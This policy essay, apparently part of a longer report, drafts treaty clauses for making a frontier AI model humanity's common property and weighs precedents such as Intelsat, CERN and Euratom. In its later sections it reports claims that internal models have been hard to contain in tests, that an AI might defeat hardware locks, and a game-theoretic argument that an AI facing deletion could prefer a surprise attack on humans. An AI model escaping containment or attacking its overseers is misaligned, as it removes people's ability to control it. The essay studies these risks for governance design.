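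Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention suits property with an owner better. If a country's continental shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from its coast, the country has the exclusive right to the oil and minerals beyond that limit, but it must pay part of their value to other parties to the Convention through the International Seabed Authority. It owes nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth. No state appears to have made such a payment yet.

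Suppose a treaty applied this scale to an AI company with steady revenue of $100 billion a year. Its home government would owe $1 billion in the sixth year and $7 billion a year from the twelfth, or about 85 cents a year for each person alive. The company would keep title and control, and the government could raise the money through an ordinary tax. But a five-year wait suits an oilfield better than a transformative AI system, which might have changed the world by then.

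European countries have gone further with nuclear material. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, plutonium and enriched uranium for civil use belong to the European Atomic Energy Community, even if a company produced them itself. The company keeps an unlimited right to use and consume the material, subject to inspections and other duties, and a system of accounts credits it with the material's value.

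A similar treaty could give an international body title to model weights and a right to inspect them, while companies continued to run their models and keep the profits. This would make the board's declaration nearly true in a narrow sense, but it would change much less than the board seems to promise.

### Proposals to make AI common heritage

In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, the international lawyer Themistoklis Tzimas proposes a treaty that would make AI systems and their creations a global commons while AI is developing toward general intelligence. Nobody would own them, the international community would manage them, everyone would share the economic benefits, and research on them would be open. The treaty would cover the stage between today's AI, which he treats as something people can own, and fully autonomous AI, which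 he expects to need some kind of legal personality.

Tzimas rejects both private and state ownership at this stage because he considers them unfair and possibly dangerous. He argues mainly that a company doesn't deserve exclusive rights in something its AI created independently of the original programming. He doesn't propose any compensation for existing owners.

This argument is reasonable for an AI system's creations. American law already refuses copyright in works that AI makes by itself, so a treaty would take little from companies on that point. It is much weaker for the system itself, which exists because a company paid to train it. The company could also insist that its product was still an ordinary thing, and Tzimas gives no clear test for when a system enters the intermediate stage.

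*Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, by the Malaysian legal scholars Khong and Mon (2023), covers components of AI, including datasets, algorithms and trained models. Khong and Mon want to free certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment with them, and they discuss open access and open data licences.

Existing owners could accept open licences voluntarily, and treaties can limit intellectual property without abolishing it. Under the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, countries must let people make accessible copies of books for blind readers without the copyright owner's permission. A much broader exception for AI would have to comply with world trade rules, which require countries to protect software copyright and trade secrets.

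Ending copyright and patents in AI also wouldn't force anyone to hand over secret model weights, which are the most valuable component. The proposal would help people who already have access to a model, but a company could respond by publishing less.

### Intelsat and CERN

Governments can avoid the problem of existing owners by building something new together. The United States and its allies did this in 1964 when they set up Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members paid for the satellites and owned shares roughly in proportion to their use of the system. The American member began with 61%, and its share fell as other countries' use grew.

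Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, proposed Intelsat in 2025 as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. They argue that it would mainly be a commercial technology, as satellites were, and that Intelsat benefited both the United States and its allies. The United States might accept the Intelsat model more readily than the Seabed Authority's, because Intelsat gave its largest user the most votes.

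That feature also makes it a poor way to carry out the declaration. Under Intelsat's later rules, a member could hold as little as 0.05% of the shares. Malawi has about 0.27% of the world's people, so the minimum holding in an AI version of Intelsat would give it less than a fifth of what it would get if shares were divided equally among everyone. It would also have to pay for its shares, and countries that already used a lot of AI would get more votes.

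Joint ownership didn't last, either. In 2001 Intelsat's members turned it into a private company and took shares in it. Private equity firms bought it in 2005 for about $3 billion, and SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, took it over in 2025. A small intergovernmental body still checks that the service reaches poor and remote countries. Intelsat's founders could have forbidden a sale, as Article 137 does for minerals on the seabed, but that might have made it harder to attract members who wanted a return.

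CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has remained public since 1954. It is a legal person that owns its equipment. Its 25 member states fund it according to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. If the members dissolve CERN, they divide what is left among themselves, so even this property ultimately belongs to a closed group of states.

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and in April 1993 CERN gave up its rights in the basic software so that anyone could use it. This is probably the closest any organisation has come to making the board's declaration work. The release worked because the software was small enough for ordinary computers and CERN didn't need to keep running it for everyone. Most of the profits still went to companies that built on the web, and CERN kept no say in what they did with it.

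Several groups have called for a "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European version in 2025 that would cost about €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would stop everyone else from trying.

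A laboratory that builds its own models takes nothing from existing companies, but it has to compete with them. CERN's annual budget, less than $2 billion, would cover under two months of Anthropic's reported computing contract with xAI. The consortium would avoid that competition by banning companies from building better models than those they already have. Companies would keep title to their old models, but some would no doubt demand compensation for the ban too.

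### The UN's work on AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others compare their policies. Neither has a mandate to hold title to an AI system or to collect and distribute its income, and no UN body appears to have proposed such a mandate as of December 2026.

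No treaty in force gives humanity a right in any AI system, so the second half of premise 5 is true. States could write such a treaty, but it would achieve little unless the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, both joined.

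## What a legal instrument would have to contain

Suppose the United States agreed to make the board's declaration true and most other governments wanted to join. They would need an American statute, because the company and most of its assets are in the United States, and a treaty to settle what everyone else is entitled to. The same seven clauses could appear in both.

### The holder

> **1.** The Holder is a legal person under the treaty and the law of every member state. It holds the Asset solely for the benefit of all human beings, living and future.

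Without this clause, the system has no recipient, which is why the declaration failed as a gift. The second sentence keeps the Holder from treating the system as its own, as the UN might.

Member states could elect half of the Holder's 20 governors, and an assembly of 1,000 adults, drawn by lot from the whole world, could elect the rest. The assembly would include roughly 175 Indians, 45 Americans and two Malawians. A lottery avoids a world election, but some governments would try to tell their citizens in the assembly how to vote, so the ballot would have to be secret.

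### The asset

> **2.** The Asset is the named model, every copy or altered version of it, every model that the company or an affiliate trains, and every model that anyone trains mainly on the output of one of these. The Asset includes the code and keys that run these models. Title passes to the Holder when training begins, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

The clause has to cover later models as well as today's weights, or humanity would soon own an obsolete model. It also covers the company's affiliates, meaning any business under the same control as the company. Extending it to strangers who distil the Asset requires a statute, because a contract can't bind people who never agreed to it. A public register of these models would prevent a buyer from claiming ignorance, a defence available to innocent buyers under the Windfall Clause.

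The clause needs a minimum size, or the Holder would own every hobbyist's chatbot that learned from the Asset's answers. The Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a natural choice, but the count for a distilled model should include the training of its teacher, the model it learned from. Otherwise, if the Asset took 10²⁷ calculations to train and a model distilled from it took 10²⁴, the distilled model would fall below the threshold. Models that perform much worse than their teacher on agreed tests should be exempt, so that hobbyists keep their chatbots.

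The clause doesn't cover a rival that trains its own model from scratch, so humanity might own a less capable system than the rival's. Congress could cover such rivals by applying the statute to every developer above the threshold, but it would have to compensate all of them.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company might never sell its most powerful model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use, because many employees doubt that anyone can release the strongest ones safely. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models.

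An internal model can still do valuable work. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A model like that could also design chips, improve the company's weaker products or trade on financial markets. Neither a right to use released products nor a right to the profits from them would give the public a share of that value. Even a share of the company's total profits might bring in nothing for years if the company spent all its income on more computing power.

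This is why clause 2 transfers title at the start of training. The rules on control and payment have to cover internal use too.

Under clause 3, the company may train, run, copy or move the Asset only under a licence from the Holder. A separate Safety Board may suspend any of these activities, including use inside the company, for 90 days at a time. Under clause 4, the company pays the Holder a fee for every hour that a chip runs the Asset, whether for a customer or for itself. Each year, the Holder divides the money left after its costs and the payments under clause 5 equally among all living people.

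Clause 3 provides the control that the Windfall Clause lacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason to let the Safety Board stop internal use. The board's members would get fixed salaries and no share of the fees, because a share would give them the same conflict of interest as a government that owns half of a company it regulates.

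Clause 4 charges a fee per chip-hour instead of taking a share of profits because chip-hours are harder to hide. The Holder could set the fee at half of what the company's best public model earns per chip-hour above its running costs. If that surplus is $2, the fee is $1. A company that ran an internal model on a million chips all year would use 8.76 billion chip-hours and owe $8.76 billion, or about $1 for each person alive. The sum would grow if AI became transformative. With 100 million chips and a surplus of $20 per chip-hour, the fee would bring in $8.76 trillion a year, or about $1,070 a person.

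In symbols, each person's yearly payment is

(*F* − *C* − *P*) / *N*,

where *F* is the total fees, *C* the Holder's costs, *P* the payments to the company for its property, and *N* the number of people alive.

### Paying the present owner

> **5.** The company receives the Asset's market value on the date of transfer, in certificates that have first claim on 95% of the Holder's income. The United States makes up any shortfall in cash. For each later model, the Holder repays the cost of training plus an agreed return.

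The statute would have to compensate the system's current owners, because a court would probably strike down an uncompensated transfer as a taking. American courts normally expect compensation in cash, but Conrail is a precedent for paying partly in securities. In the 1970s Congress moved the property of bankrupt railroads into Conrail, a new company, and paid for it largely with Conrail's own securities. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the owners could still sue the government for any shortfall.

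At a value of $1.5 trillion and 5% interest, the certificates would cost $75 billion a year in interest. If $100 billion a year went to repaying them, the company would have its money back after about 28 years. If the system became transformative and $1 trillion a year went to repaying them, repayment would take less than two years. Humanity would therefore get most of the income soonest in the case that matters most. If the system didn't become transformative, American taxpayers would carry the loss so that everyone on Earth could have a chance at the gain, and it's hard to see Congress voting for that.

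The last sentence of clause 5 deals with successor models. A company would stop training new models if it lost title to each one without payment. Some of the employees Mills spoke to might welcome that, but the instrument shouldn't cause it by accident.

### Standing and the lock

> **6.** A public advocate, independent of the Holder, may inspect all records and may sue the Holder, the company or a member state. If the advocate refuses to act, any 10,000 people from at least ten countries may sue instead. No defendant may claim immunity.

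This clause avoids the problem in charity law, where enforcement depends on whether one state official decides to act. The waiver of immunity matters because courts usually can't hear claims against international organisations. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. When victims sued in New York, an appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune.

American federal courts also require a concrete harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't remove this requirement by giving people a right to sue. Losing even a dollar qualifies, but a general interest in AI that benefits humanity wouldn't. The equal payments in clause 4 would therefore give the farmer in Malawi a small income and a better chance of being heard in court.

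> **7.** The Holder may not sell, mortgage or give away the Asset, or license it permanently. Member states may amend clauses 2 to 6 by a four-fifths vote if the citizens' assembly agrees. Nobody may amend clause 1 or this clause.

Intelsat's members sold it because nothing stopped them. Clause 7 would stop the Holder from selling the system, but Congress could still repeal the statute despite the treaty. The Holder's title would make that expensive if courts followed Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for property that the US government had seized. Congress could then take back the system only by paying for it. The statute would have to make clear that the Holder's title is permanent, or the government could argue that it had always been free to withdraw it.

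### A successor trained abroad

Suppose the instrument takes effect in January 2028. The company transfers Model A to the Holder, takes a licence and keeps running it. The company also has a subsidiary in a Gulf state that has not joined the treaty, and in February 2029 it sells 51% of that subsidiary to a local fund. In March the subsidiary rents 200,000 chips and trains Model B mainly on Model A's output, and the company reports none of this.

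Outsiders could notice the training but probably not what it was for. With cooling, 200,000 chips would draw about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes. The chip supplier and the power company would know that somebody was training a large model. The records for Model A, unless the company had altered them, might show a customer buying trillions of words and selling nothing.

An engineer is more likely to expose the scheme. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government and sues on its behalf can keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The instrument could copy this rule with a cap, since 15% of a $300 billion model would be $45 billion. The engineer takes her evidence to the public advocate, who sues the company in an American federal court.

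The company argues that the subsidiary is a separate legal person and, since the sale, no longer an affiliate. This defence could succeed if the definition covered only the company and the businesses it controls. But clause 2 also covers any model that anyone trains mainly on the Asset's output, so the case depends on whether Model B was trained that way. The engineer's records would help establish this, as would hidden quirks that Model A's developers had planted in its answers, if Model B had picked them up.

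Congress would also have to state clearly in the American statute that it applies abroad, because courts otherwise presume that a US statute doesn't. The advocate could instead take the subsidiary to arbitration, a private trial whose result courts in more than 170 countries will enforce under a 1958 convention. But the subsidiary would have to have agreed to arbitrate, and one that bought Model A's output through an ordinary customer account might have agreed only to the terms of use.

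If the advocate wins, the court can make several useful orders against the company:

- declare that the Holder owns Model B
- order the company to hand over any copy and key it has
- appoint someone to vote the company's remaining 49% of the subsidiary
- take the company's profits from the scheme, and fine it or jail its officers if they disobey

The Holder could also cancel the licence for Model A, which would shut down most of the company's business. This threat should deter a breach better than damages would, because the company couldn't pay to keep the model.

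The orders, however, have no force in the Gulf state, where the local fund controls the subsidiary and a court could ignore the American judgment. Member states could refuse to buy services from Model B and stop selling chips to whoever ran it, but they couldn't make the Gulf state delete it. The seabed authority likewise can't compel countries that never joined.

The advocate would also need a court to act quickly. Musk's suit against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict, and after that long Model B might be out of date and its successor in training. The most valuable order would be one in the first week freezing transfers of money, staff and chips to the subsidiary.

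### Locks that need several keys

Controls built into the hardware could stop the system faster than a court could. Bostrom would use cryptographic keys to protect investors from a government, and they could also protect humanity from the company and the Holder. If the chips that run the Asset needed permission from seven of twelve independent key holders, any six could stop the system by refusing, and the company would have to win over seven to get around them.

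The number of keys required involves a trade-off. If the chips needed eleven keys out of twelve, any two governments could switch off a system that hospitals relied on, and might demand concessions to keep it running. If the chips needed two, a company would have to corrupt only two key holders.

A lock also protects only the chips that contain it. The developers would have to keep the weights encrypted so that ordinary chips couldn't run them, and a dishonest engineer could still copy a decrypted version. The system might also find a flaw in these protections, since the strongest internal models have been difficult to contain in tests, according to Mills's sources. Bostrom suggests a cruder last resort, in which countries could seize the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises. Seizure doesn't depend on the software being sound, but it can't retrieve weights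 that someone has already copied.

### Whether humanity should own it at all

Even a perfectly drafted instrument would leave one agent acting for eight billion principals. If the Holder owed each person $100 a year, nobody would have a good reason to spend a week reading its accounts. Its staff would know this, and might gradually start to serve themselves or the governments that elect half of the governors.

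Pension savers don't read the accounts either. They rely on auditors, legal duties and a few people with the power to sue, and clause 6 gives the advocate the same job. But pension savers can often move their money or vote for a government to tighten the rules, while nobody can leave humanity's fund. The Holder would probably be a mediocre agent. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, currently a company whose controllers most people didn't help choose.

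Concentrated power is a more serious worry. A single body with title to the world's most powerful AI system would be a tempting target for capture, and secrecy would make capture easier. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. The draft divides power among the Holder, the Safety Board, the company and the key holders, but powers divided on paper can be pooled again in an emergency. Creating several Holders, each with a different company's system, would make each a less tempting target, but the Holders might then race each other.

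Governments might also get most of the benefit without title, and without first having to find $1.5 trillion. They could charge the fee in clause 4 as a tax, require licences for internal models, and agree by treaty to share the revenue. This objection is largely right about money and safety, and a country that wanted only those things should choose taxes and regulation. Title mainly adds protection against a government changing its mind, because taking property back requires compensation and repealing a tax does not. That protection is worth a lot to people who have no vote in the country that makes the laws, but other people would have to pay for it.

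Bostrom raises the related problem that a fully inclusive project, such as one run by the UN, may not suit the people who now hold power or could fund it. He also doubts that an international organisation could keep up with competitors. Leaving the company in charge of daily operations helps the project keep up but does little to make it suit those in power or potential funders.

The last objection is that no court could bind a company that controlled such a system. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The city's human residents would soon hold the real power, whatever the laws required. The example is about humans trying to own property among far more capable AIs, but a company that controlled those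 AIs could ignore a judge just as easily.

A company still depends on people who can be sent to prison, and on electricity, chips and customers, all of which give a court leverage over it. The instrument would therefore have to be in force, with its safeguards in place, well before the company could do without them. A later declaration would depend on the company's goodwill, however well it was drafted.

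### If the system could own things itself

The draft assumes that an AI system is property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that law should give artificial general intelligence the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, much as corporations can. They think this would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems can suffer, because an AI system whose owner may delete it at any time has a reason to attack humans first. It would still have that reason if humanity owned it instead of a company.

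"AI Rights for Human Safety" models conflict between humans and an AI as a game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach.

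Small contracts could help keep the peace, because courts can enforce them. For example, the AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This result depends more on patience than Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a week, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 3% a year would prefer a successful surprise attack, no matter how long trading could have lasted. These numbers are illustrative, and real trades could be much more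 frequent, but an impatient AI would still be a problem.

Trade also requires that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI became better at every task. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. If it were short of energy instead, people would be using up the resource it needed most, and the argument would fail.

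They would withhold some rights, including those to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and full privacy. AI systems might also have to report how they used computing power and share copies of their weights. Much of clause 3 could therefore be kept as regulation, but clause 2 could not, because the Holder can't own an AI system that is free to choose its own work.

The Holder could still own a claim on the system's income. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* suggests paying AI companies a share of their creations' earnings and taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. If the Holder received the company's share instead, and that share was 20% of $1 trillion a year, each person would get about $24 a year. The Holder could also buy chips and rent them to the system. Chips might be the better investment, because an AI needs computing power for almost anything it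 does.

A claim on earnings would be easy to evade unless it followed every copy of the system. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes a paper by Claudio Zucca, who warns that people could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their activities among many of them, each with little capital. Zucca is concerned about who pays for accidents, but splitting activities this way could also move income out of the Holder's reach.

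American states are mostly moving in the opposite direction from Salib and Goldstein. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to environmental elements and Utah's to land, so neither state could let a river own itself, as New Zealand has. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

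Some governments are more open to the idea. Argentina's proposed "non-human corporations" would let AI run a company, but the bill requires a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a kind of company run entirely by an AI agent. They oppose this because they think almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until humans lost power. They want the law to require human control of every AI system.

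An eighth clause could cover either outcome by converting the Holder's title into a claim on a fixed share of the system's earnings if member states recognise the system as a person. But collective ownership would make that recognition less likely. If everyone alive received $1,070 a year because the system was property, everyone would have a financial reason to deny it rights, even if it deserved them.
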